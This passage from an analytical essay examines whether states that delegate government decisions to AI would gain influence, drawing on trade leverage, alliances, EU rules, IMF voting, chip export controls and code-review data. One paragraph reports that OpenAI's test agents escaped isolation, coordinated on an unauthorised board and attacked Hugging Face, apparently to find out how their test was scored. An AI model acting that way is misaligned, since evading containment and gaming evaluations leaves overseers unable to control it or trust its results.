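- its leaders' belief that they must copy a more successful rival.

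## How wealth, alliances, rules and institutions change other states

In the three-state example, A's share of world influence grew from 40 to 59 per cent while B's government changed nothing. But a state of that size can also put pressure on B by deciding who sells in its market, joins its alliance or borrows from a fund it controls. Nuclear deterrence does little to stop this. Such pressure can give more weight to states that already delegate control to AI or push other states to do the same, but it can also spread restraint if the powerful states want humans to stay in charge.

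### Wealth

A country gains bargaining power over a trading partner when stopping the trade would hurt the partner more. The economist Albert Hirschman described an extreme case in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In 1938 Germany bought 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports, while trade with Bulgaria made up less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade. Bulgaria therefore had far more reason than Germany to avoid a dispute.

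Unequal growth creates such imbalances. Suppose trade between A and B stays at 3 per cent of world output. At the start, that trade equals 7.5 per cent of each country's output. Twenty years later, it equals about 5 per cent of A's output and 11 per cent of B's, so ending it would cost B roughly twice as much relative to its size.

Financial pressure can work on a state with nuclear weapons. Britain had tested its first bomb in 1952, and in the autumn of 1956 it attacked Egypt with France and Israel. Investors sold sterling, and Britain's reserves fell by $279 million in November. The Eisenhower administration refused to help and blocked British access to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) until Britain agreed to leave Egypt. A week after Britain announced its withdrawal, the IMF approved $1.3 billion. Oil shortages and pressure at the United Nations also pushed Britain to withdraw, but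 its nuclear weapons could not help it get credit, especially from an ally.

The United States and China are much harder to influence this way, because each can hurt the other. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China raised its own to 125 per cent in response. China also started requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, and some car factories elsewhere soon ran short of them. In May the two governments each cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points.

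In all these cases the stronger side wanted something for itself, such as a withdrawal or better terms of trade, and had little interest in how the other country made its decisions. A state that believed delegation made countries stronger would have even less reason to force it on a rival, since that would strengthen a competitor. If delegating states grow faster, their wealth will give them more influence, but they are unlikely to use it to make their rivals delegate.

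### Alliances

A state wants its allies to be strong, and it needs their forces to work with its own. The equipment of an alliance's strongest member therefore tends to become the standard. In 1951 Britain adopted a new rifle with a 7-millimetre round that its experts preferred. The United States insisted on its own 7.62-millimetre round, Churchill's government dropped the British rifle, and NATO adopted the American calibre as its standard. American troops switched to a 5.56-millimetre rifle during the Vietnam War, and in 1980 NATO made that calibre a standard too.

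Standards lead to dependence on whoever makes the equipment. A buyer of American aircraft also needs American software, spare parts and training. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States supplied 64 per cent of the arms that European NATO members imported in 2020–24, up from 52 per cent in the previous five years.

Of the four channels, alliances seem the most likely to spread delegation. If American forces passed targets between machines within seconds, an ally that required an officer to study each target would slow every joint operation. Its generals would ask for an exemption from that requirement, and its government might grant one without deciding to hand over control. But dependence on an ally can also spread restraint. In the early 1970s South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract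 plutonium. The United States, which kept about 40,000 troops in the country, warned that the purchase would put the whole relationship at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

Nuclear weapons weaken a stronger ally's influence over a state. France tested a bomb in 1960, and in 1966 Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's integrated command and told American troops to leave the country. This was safer because France had its own deterrent. The United States and China have no stronger ally to please, so alliances affect them mainly through the number of countries that adopt their systems.

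The US government now promotes the spread of AI among friendly states. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models and applications, with help from federal lenders. One stated purpose is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A ministry that buys such a package does not have to delegate decisions to the AI, but it would rely on a foreign supplier's choices about how much the system does before it prompts an official.

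### Rules

States accept the most far-reaching rules in exchange for membership of something valuable. In 1993 the European Union announced that candidates from central and eastern Europe would need stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to apply EU law, which by 2004 ran to about 80,000 pages. The ten countries that joined that year had a combined output of only about 5 per cent of the existing members', so they could negotiate delays in applying the rules but hardly any changes to them. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks because of Vladimír Mečiar's authoritarian government. Voters replaced his government the next year, partly for this reason, and Slovakia joined with the others in 2004.

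The EU has less influence over a country once it has joined. Hungary's government brought courts and media under closer control after 2010, and the EU could do little except withhold money. A rule that candidates must keep humans in charge of public decisions might also become harder to enforce after they join.

Entry conditions have also changed China, a nuclear-armed great power, which joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 after fifteen years of negotiation. According to a 2018 Chinese government white paper, the central government revised or repealed more than 2,300 laws and regulations to comply, and average tariffs fell from 15.3 to 9.8 per cent by 2010. China accepted these trade rules because it wanted the trade, but it refused changes that would have threatened the Communist Party's rule, and the party kept control of the banks, the largest companies and the courts.

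EU rules also reach countries that never apply to join. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* explains that it works through markets, without the agreement a treaty needs or the threats behind sanctions. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gives five conditions for it. The EU must have a large market, officials able to enforce its rules and the will to make those rules strict. It must also regulate something that cannot move away, such as sales to European consumers. Companies must find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate version for Europe.

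For example, a 2022 EU law required new phones to have a USB-C socket by the end of 2024. Apple, which had used its own connector for a decade, put USB-C in the iPhone in September 2023 and sold that model everywhere, though no American or Chinese law required USB-C. Bradford argues that other states can do little to constrain this kind of power, and a nuclear arsenal is irrelevant to it.

The Brussels effect is much weaker on governments than on companies. China's 2021 privacy law borrows heavily from the European one but leaves the state wide access to personal data. A government that sells nothing in Europe has no commercial reason to follow European rules in its own offices.

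This limits what the EU's AI Act can do, even though the Act contains the closest thing to an anti-delegation rule in any large market. For uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit, public benefits and policing, the Act requires designs that let a person understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. A company that builds these controls for European customers may well sell the same product in Brazil. But the Act also requires the European employer or agency to assign competent people to oversee the system, and no one outside the EU has to do that. A Brazilian buyer could therefore have a stop button that nobody has the time or authority to press.

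The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024, but in 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act could spread restraint in civilian products, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even when EU members use them. Pressure from rivalry between states is likely to be strongest in those areas.

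### Votes that outlast power

International institutions turn influence into formal rights, such as the IMF's right to attach conditions when it lends to governments that are short of foreign currency. When South Korea borrowed $21 billion from the IMF in December 1997, it agreed to raise the limit on foreign ownership of listed companies from 26 to 50 per cent within weeks. Even Russia, a nuclear power, accepted IMF conditions on taxes and budgets throughout the 1990s. China has more than $3 trillion in reserves, so it does not need to borrow from the IMF or accept its conditions.

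A country's vote in the IMF depends mainly on its quota, the amount it pays in. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. It began with about a third of the votes. As its share fell towards 20 per cent, the members raised the required majority from 80 to 85 per cent, which preserved the American veto.

One objection to the idea of selection by influence is that institutions lag behind power and protect members in decline. China produces about 17 per cent of world output at market prices but has about 6 per cent of IMF votes. In 2010 the members agreed to raise its share to that level from under 4 per cent, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. A review in 2023 increased every quota by half, which left the shares unchanged. Britain and France each produce about 3 per cent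 of world output and still have permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council.

The lag can be large enough to affect delegation. In the three-state example, weighted delegation rises from 0.44 to 0.55 over twenty years if influence follows output. Weighted delegation would stay at 0.44 if influence depended only on votes fixed at the start, and would reach about 0.50 if influence depended equally on output and votes. A state that keeps humans in charge could therefore lose ground economically and still keep blocking rules it dislikes for decades.

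This protection lasts only while the institution matters, and rising states that cannot get more votes in it can set up another. China did this with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 with 57 founding members. China has more than a quarter of the votes, and major decisions need three-quarters, so it can veto them, as the United States can in the IMF.

China is now doing something similar for AI. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 states including China signed the founding agreement a year later, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the organisation is outside the UN system and that its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia,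 Pakistan and Ethiopia. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and endorsed the new body. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, quotes him as saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." The body's declared aims are for AI to be beneficial, safe and fair. Xi called there for AI to remain under human control, according to *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom. These aims leave open which decisions a member must reserve for people. The training may do more to shape how members govern, since officials tend to run their ministries with the systems they learned on, and those systems could be built for close human review or for very little.

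### Payment networks and chips

Some institutions matter because many countries' business passes through them. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). They call this *weaponized interdependence*. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

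Their main case is SWIFT, a Belgian-based cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. In 2010, nineteen Iranian banks and twenty-five other Iranian institutions relied on it. In March 2012, after the US Senate's banking committee backed sanctions on SWIFT itself, the EU ordered it to disconnect the sanctioned Iranian banks. This shut Iran's largest banks, including the central bank, out of the international payment system. Regaining access became one of Iran's main aims in the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement. When the United States left that agreement in 2018, SWIFT dropped key Iranian banks again, although this time the EU objected.

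Farrell and Newman found that a state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies running it if it is to exploit the hub. The United States could collect vast amounts of data from its internet companies, but it had no legal means to make them cut other countries off. They add that the approach also fails in markets without a hub, such as oil, which has too many buyers and sellers for any one state to control.

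One scholar compares disconnection from SWIFT to "crossing the nuclear threshold" in finance. Russia's experience suggests this is an exaggeration for a large country. In March 2022 the EU had seven Russian banks disconnected, and later added others, but it spared Gazprombank because Europe still had to pay for gas. Russia's output fell by less than 2 per cent that year and grew again in 2023. By then about a third of its exports were priced in Chinese yuan, compared with almost none before the war. The sanctions made Russia poorer than it would have been and more dependent on China, but they did not end the war.

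Advanced chips have tighter chokepoints than payments. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading chips. The industry uses American designs and tools so widely that the US government can claim authority over many chips made abroad. In October 2022 it stopped sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them.

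Chinese companies got round the ban by smuggling chips through other countries or renting computing power in foreign data centres. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes an American indictment that accuses smugglers of using hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its rules to close both routes. Exporters now need licences to send high-performance chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres with American AI chips must check their customers more strictly, dpa-AFX reports. China called the rules "economic coercion". At least two of the countries that now depend on American permission for these chips, Indonesia and Brazil, are also founding members of China's new AI organisation.

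These rules work against the exports programme because they make some sales of American AI abroad harder. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes the aim as limiting China's ability to train its best models on American chips. That may preserve an American lead, but it does not require anyone to keep humans in charge. A government could make human review a condition of a chip licence, much as suppliers of nuclear fuel require inspections, but the American controls cover who gets the chips and how powerful the chips are.

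Cutting a rival off also encourages it to build its own supply, and if the rival succeeds, the chokepoint loses its value. Farrell and Newman expected this response from targeted states. The United States still allows China to buy the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, under licence. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. According to InfoCom, Nvidia, which has an interest in selling there, had already complained in its annual report that being shut out of the Chinese market helped competitors build larger followings among customers and developers.

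### Selection by admission

States can also put pressure on a form of government by refusing to deal with it. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, uses this to explain why sovereign states replaced their rivals in Europe. Around 1300, kingdoms such as France competed with city-states such as Venice and with leagues of trading towns. The best-known league, the Hansa, dominated Baltic trade and fought wars against Denmark, England, Holland and Sweden. It was not obvious that kingdoms would win, since in the mid-fifteenth century Venice and its mainland territories had 60 per cent more revenue than France.

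The Hansa had trouble because nobody could be sure whom it represented. It negotiated treaties as a league, but each town decided whether to ratify them. In 1437 its Prussian towns refused to sign a peace with England, but the league still demanded that those towns receive its benefits. English negotiators later asked for a list of member towns to tell which ships were entitled to Hanseatic privileges. The league refused because it feared that the crown would make separate deals with the towns. When England complained of piracy, the league replied that it did not control its members.

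A king could make a promise on behalf of everyone inside a known border, so rulers preferred to deal with other rulers of the same kind. Spruyt writes that at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the Hanseatic League but let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as individual cities. (The treaty signed at Osnabrück includes "the Hanseatic towns" in the peace, but as a group of towns rather than one power.) Other towns accepted the protection of territorial rulers. The league held its last general assembly in 1669.

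Conquest does not explain the end of the Hansa well. No single defeat ended it, and tiny German principalities that could not have beaten it survived into the nineteenth century. They were weak, but other states recognised them as the right sort of partner. The league's towns also survived, and Hamburg is richer today than it ever was as a member. The league itself, a way of organising power across many towns, disappeared after other governments had made membership less useful.

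Spruyt treats admission as one cause among several. Kingdoms were also better at unifying coinage, courts and measures, which helped them raise money and armies, and territorial rulers gradually took over some of the Hansa's towns. Shifting trade routes hurt the Hansa too. He concedes that the Hansa would have been hard to exclude when it was strongest. Refusing to deal with a form of government seems to work best when that form is already weakening.

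Exclusion therefore works poorly against a great power. The United States withheld full diplomatic recognition from the People's Republic of China, which did not get China's seat at the UN until 1971, for almost thirty years. The country tested a nuclear bomb in 1964 and remained a one-party state throughout. Other governments eventually ended the exclusion because China was too important to ignore.

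If some states delegate to AI, admission could favour either those states or the ones that don't. Governments might distrust a partner whose leaders could not explain or control what their own systems would do, much as the English distrusted the Hansa. They could then insist that a responsible human approve every treaty, loan and military agreement, which would put delegating states at a disadvantage. But if the largest economies came to settle customs disputes or share intelligence between machines in seconds, a country whose officials took a week might be left out. It would still be independent but would have a strong reason to delegate. Spruyt's history suggests that the outcome would depend on which kind of state was already a more attractive partner when the practice took hold.

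### Restraint between the two leading powers

The United States and China can set an example for other states without pressuring them in any of these ways. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control of nuclear weapons, following a similar commitment by Britain, France and the United States in 2022. The 2024 statement had no enforcement or inspection, but it required little of either side. A machine that launched missiles after a false alarm could lead to its own country being destroyed, so each government has good reason to keep a person in charge of that decision even if the other cheats.

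Donald Trump and Xi appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reports. The Chinese account was vaguer, with Xinhua reporting only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

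It would be harder to keep than the promise about nuclear weapons. In a conventional battle, an army that let machines choose targets might gain a few decisive seconds, so each side would want to know that the other was not cheating. A requirement that a human be "involved" could also mean very little, because a general who approves an offensive in the morning is involved even if machines choose every target that day.

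## Whether delegation to AI would shift influence, and how fast

Influence would shift towards states that delegate only if leaving people out of decisions brought a lasting gain across the whole economy, beyond what the same machines bring under human control. The few decisive seconds an army might save by letting machines choose targets would not be enough on their own.

Suppose a state without AI grows at 2 per cent a year, a state that uses AI under human control at 4 per cent, and a state that delegates to AI at 4.5 per cent. The state without AI grows 2.5 percentage points more slowly than the state that delegates, but the state that keeps control grows only 0.5 points more slowly. Most forecasts about AI and national power estimate the total benefit of AI. Evidence on the added benefit of delegating is scarce, and the best of it comes from software companies.

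### What human review costs

Programmers usually submit their work as *pull requests*, bundles of changes that a colleague checks before they become part of the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21 requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Other things also changed over that time, and the researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5.

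The company moved towards delegation mostly because its staff did not have time to review everything. The number of requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. People still approved about half of all requests without comment, but each reviewer now approved about twice as many this way. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI approve some requests by itself.

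The totals allow a rough estimate of how much volume the company would have lost by keeping its old standard. Reviewers commented on 39 per cent of the original volume and later on 21 per cent of a volume 3.1 times as large, so they commented on about 1.7 times as many requests. If they could have done no more, keeping the 39 per cent rate would have limited the company to 1.7 times its original volume, a little over half of what it did handle. Requiring a person to at least look at 89 per cent of requests would have reduced the volume by about a quarter. Both losses are probably overestimated, because the company could have hired or trained more reviewers.

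He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss defects that build up slowly. The researchers treat the company as a near-best case for AI because it did not limit spending on AI tools and much of its code was new.

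However, more code does not mean much more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who used every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180 per cent more changes to code and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more software. The number of new apps rose in most of the large app stores, but total use of new apps did not.

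Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human steps that remain between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with two equally important inputs, machine work *a* and human work *h*, shows how much this matters. Output is then

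*y* = ((*a*⁻³ + *h*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, doubling machine work raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited machine work raises it by only 26 per cent, because human work then limits output.

Supporters of the displacement argument can cite this result, because a rival that removed people from the remaining steps would escape the limit. But those steps include deciding which software is worth releasing. App use has also stayed flat, which suggests that the limit is partly set by customer demand, and a company would not gain customers by ending code review.

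Reviewers can also use AI themselves. In the surveys for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers who answered used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on it were valid. These developers adopted AI without delegating the review to it. Using AI this way has not solved the problem of volume, according to the same study, but it helps reviewers get more done in each hour.

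A state that reviews its machines' work keeps losing influence only if the burden of review grows. If review always takes a tenth of the state's output, the state is a tenth poorer than a rival that delegates but grows just as fast, so its share of world influence drops once and then holds steady. If the number of competent reviewers is fixed while the machines' work keeps multiplying, the state falls further behind every year. Selection by unequal influence requires this growing burden.

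### What weak control costs

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI then paused training on its latest models for two weeks while preparing them for release, as Axios reported in August, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

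OpenAI had not decided to give these agents any authority and believed it had contained them, so it lost control rather than handing it over. A state that had stopped checking its systems would presumably take longer to notice such a failure.

Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, which seems small compared with the volume the software company might have lost to human review. But a company can stop a training run and wait, while a government that had dismissed its tax inspectors or air traffic controllers could not spend two weeks with their replacement machines switched off.

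Rare disasters can cancel a steady growth advantage. Delegation might add one percentage point to a state's yearly growth but occasionally cause a failure that permanently destroys a fifth of its output. In that case, the state would lose on balance if such failures happened more often than about once in 22 years. Nobody knows how often they would happen. The risk may also fall as engineers learn from incidents like OpenAI's, in which case states that delegate later would do so more safely than those that delegate first.

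### Why states may differ from firms

All of this evidence is about firms and about programming, which suits machines unusually well because programmers can test code before releasing it and undo a bad change in minutes. A finance ministry has no comparable way to test a tax reform, so its officials may learn only years later that a machine was wrong.

A government also has more choice about which decisions people review. The software company had to handle thousands of mostly small requests a month. A state that keeps humans in charge of its main decisions could let machines route parcels and schedule trains, while people decide on budgets, laws, appointments and the use of force. These decisions are few and already take weeks or months, so reviewing them properly would cost a tiny part of national output. Review would become a large burden if competition rewards speed in the decisions that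 matter most, as it may in a battle or a cyberattack, or if thousands of routine choices add up to a policy that nobody chose.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind. Evidence from software makes this believable where work is plentiful and easy to check, but it doesn't measure how much growth a country would lose by keeping people in charge of its government.

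### When a lead feeds on itself

In the three-state example, A's growth lead stayed constant, and A took 68 years to reach 90 per cent of world influence. A lead could also widen by itself, a possibility Tom Davidson explores in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as speculative. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone, so his argument applies well to states that nuclear weapons protect.

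Rich countries today can use their output to build machines, but they cannot quickly produce more workers. AI and robots that could do all human work would remove this limit. A country could spend its output on more artificial workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson represents this for an isolated country with

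*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* · *Y*₀ · *t*)

where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* sets how strongly size feeds growth. In this formula the growth rate at any moment equals *k* times the current size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With *k* = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the two economies develop as follows.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
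|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

The larger economy's share rises from two-thirds of the total to 98 per cent, passing 90 per cent after about 44 years. If the two economies had kept growing at 2 and 1 per cent, reaching 90 per cent would have taken about 150 years. Most of the change comes very late, so a government looking at the figures in year 25 would see the gap widening rather slowly.

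The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it must stop being accurate before then. Land, energy and the time needed to build things would slow growth at some point. Davidson's argument requires only a few years of extraordinary growth before that point. He thinks that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to pull decisively ahead, and that it might double in weeks near the limits of technology.

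His model compares large economies with small ones and does not include human control, but control could affect *k*. Suppose two economies both start at size 1, and human review lowers *k* from 0.012 to 0.010 in one of them. After 50 years, the economy that delegates to AI is only a quarter larger, but after 80 years it is five times as large. Accelerating growth would therefore make even a modest reduction in *k* decisive, given enough time. But the economy with the larger *k* · *Y*₀ ends up larger, so the state that keeps people in charge would come out ahead if it started a quarter larger.

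### What could hold the leader back

Davidson considers four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries that trade with one another grow as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would outgrow the American one. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

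He thinks this is feasible. By his figures, Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise relative to the rest of the world would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. By the same reasoning, states that refuse to delegate could tolerate some loss of speed if they produced most of the world's output and traded freely among themselves.

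No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. It could also threaten a break to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

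He takes *technological diffusion*, the spread of a technology by trade, copying or theft, much more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, and Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades this way. In AI, even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, made similar systems easier to build.

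The leading country's companies would have good reason to spread the technology. Davidson imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to use existing German factories to build better robots. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. Since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, he expects most manufacturing to stay outside it. The US government could forbid American firms from selling AI services abroad, but the firms would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

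The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might never form the first bloc. Davidson finds this objection interesting but weak, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

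He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending current export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states. He also describes a small group that seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, which would let it block trades that a normal government could not. Automation would help the group coordinate, but its members would still make the main decisions, and only ordinary citizens and officials would have lost control.

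His model also assumes that large countries grow faster than small ones. That has not generally been true so far, because a firm in Singapore or Denmark can buy foreign machines and use foreign ideas. AI would have to weaken this diffusion for size to matter as much as the formula implies.

### Forecasts of a second divergence

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. It looks at investment, performance and use of today's AI, and sets aside AI that could do all human work. The United States leads on most measures, with $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 compared with $9 billion in China.

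Forecasts of AI's effect on output differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent in total over ten years, less than 0.2 points of extra growth a year. Goldman Sachs expects 7 per cent worldwide over the same period, or about 0.7 points a year. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, estimate 20 to 45 per cent, or 1.8 to 3.8 points a year. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calculated in 2001 that an economy in which machines could do every human task might grow by 45 per cent a year.

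Acemoglu's figure is low because he multiplies two modest numbers. He estimates that within ten years firms will find it profitable to automate about 5 per cent of work with AI, cutting its cost by about 14 per cent. Productivity then rises by about 0.7 per cent, and extra investment accounts for the rest of his figure. He took the savings from experiments with the AI tools of 2023, and newer systems can do far more. But anyone who disagrees with him still has to show which jobs AI will take over and how soon the savings will reach the whole economy. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect even human-level AI to speed up growth very much.

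AI investment added 1.3 per cent to American output at an annual rate in the first half of 2025. The Council of Economic Advisers thinks this seems to rule out the lowest forecasts, but that does not follow, because spending on data centres counts as output during construction, whether or not the finished centres raise productivity, and an investment boom can end.

Other countries may not get the same access to AI as American firms. Leicht warns in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the roughly 190 countries without a leading AI developer could keep growing and still become unimportant. When Anthropic gave a few organisations early access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list included none outside the United States. By late May, some American firms had had access for two months. Leicht expects such delays to become normal and their effects to add up, especially in cybersecurity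 and financial trading, where a good system does not help if a rival has a better one.

The peripheral countries Leicht describes would live well by today's standards. They would sell machines and suits, earn a shrinking share of a fast-growing world economy, and have little say in what happened elsewhere. This is very close to selection by unequal influence, without conquest. Leicht assumes that AI will keep improving fast and that the gains will go mainly to American developers, so his essay describes what would follow from a great divergence and is not evidence that one is coming.

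Both forecasts are about who has the best AI and uses it widely. A country with excellent AI in every factory and hospital could still let people make its main decisions, and Leicht would not put it on the periphery. A government that kept foreign AI out to protect its independence would end up on the periphery even if it let a second-rate domestic system run its ministries.

### How fast the technology spreads

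The abilities of the best AI models soon become widely available. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the lag seven or eight months. In August the consultants Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open models could do many of the same programming tasks as the closed ones that companies pay for.

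Use of AI is spreading as well. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, which has a modest and shrinking lead over other countries. AI use raised output by only 3.6 per cent.

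A short lag limits how far a leader can get ahead. If a country follows the leader's path eight months late, the leader's economy is less than 3 per cent larger when it grows at 4 per cent a year, and about 60 per cent larger when it doubles every year. The second gap is serious but stable. In the example with *k* = 0.01, the larger economy has a size of 50 in year 48 and 100 in year 49. A rival following one year behind would be half its size in year 49, whereas the isolated rival is a fifty-first of its size.

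The lag of four to eight months between models is closer to a minimum for the lag between economies than a forecast of it. A country can download a model in an afternoon, but it needs chips, electricity and skilled people to use it at scale. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, though the data cover only a fraction of the world total. Leicht also thinks followers will find it harder to keep up as training costs rise, and he notes that some Chinese companies seem to be giving up open release.

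Military effects may take much longer. AI is a *general-purpose technology*, one that changes many industries at once, as steam and electricity did. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe examine how electricity changed armed forces in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The effects were broad but slow, because armies and navies depended on civilian industries and engineers that took decades to develop. This slow pace gives rivals time to respond, but Ding and Dafoe argue that the military with the closest links to a strong civilian industry gains most, so the technology can reinforce an existing lead.

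If a state that delegated to AI found better ways to run a power grid or discover drugs, other states could buy or copy the results and keep their own officials in charge. But they could not match the speed of its decisions without delegating too, because that speed comes from not waiting for people to decide. Faster decision-making is therefore the advantage that delegating states are most likely to keep. The evidence from software does not measure how much of a country's growth depends on it.

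### The growth gap that the argument needs

Delegating states would need a large growth advantage to take charge of world affairs within a few decades through unequal growth alone. Suppose they start with 40 per cent of world influence, influence follows output, and the other states grow at 2 per cent a year. The delegating states then need to grow faster than the others by the following number of percentage points a year.

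| Time allowed | To reach half | To reach two-thirds | To reach 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.1 | 5.8 | 14.2 |
| 30 years | 1.4 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| 40 years | 1.0 | 2.8 | 6.9 |

The European Union has had a growth gap at the lower end of this range. Its share of world output fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, which implies that it grew about 1.8 points a year more slowly than the rest of the world. Despite that decline, the EU still has enough influence to make Apple change the charging port on its phones.

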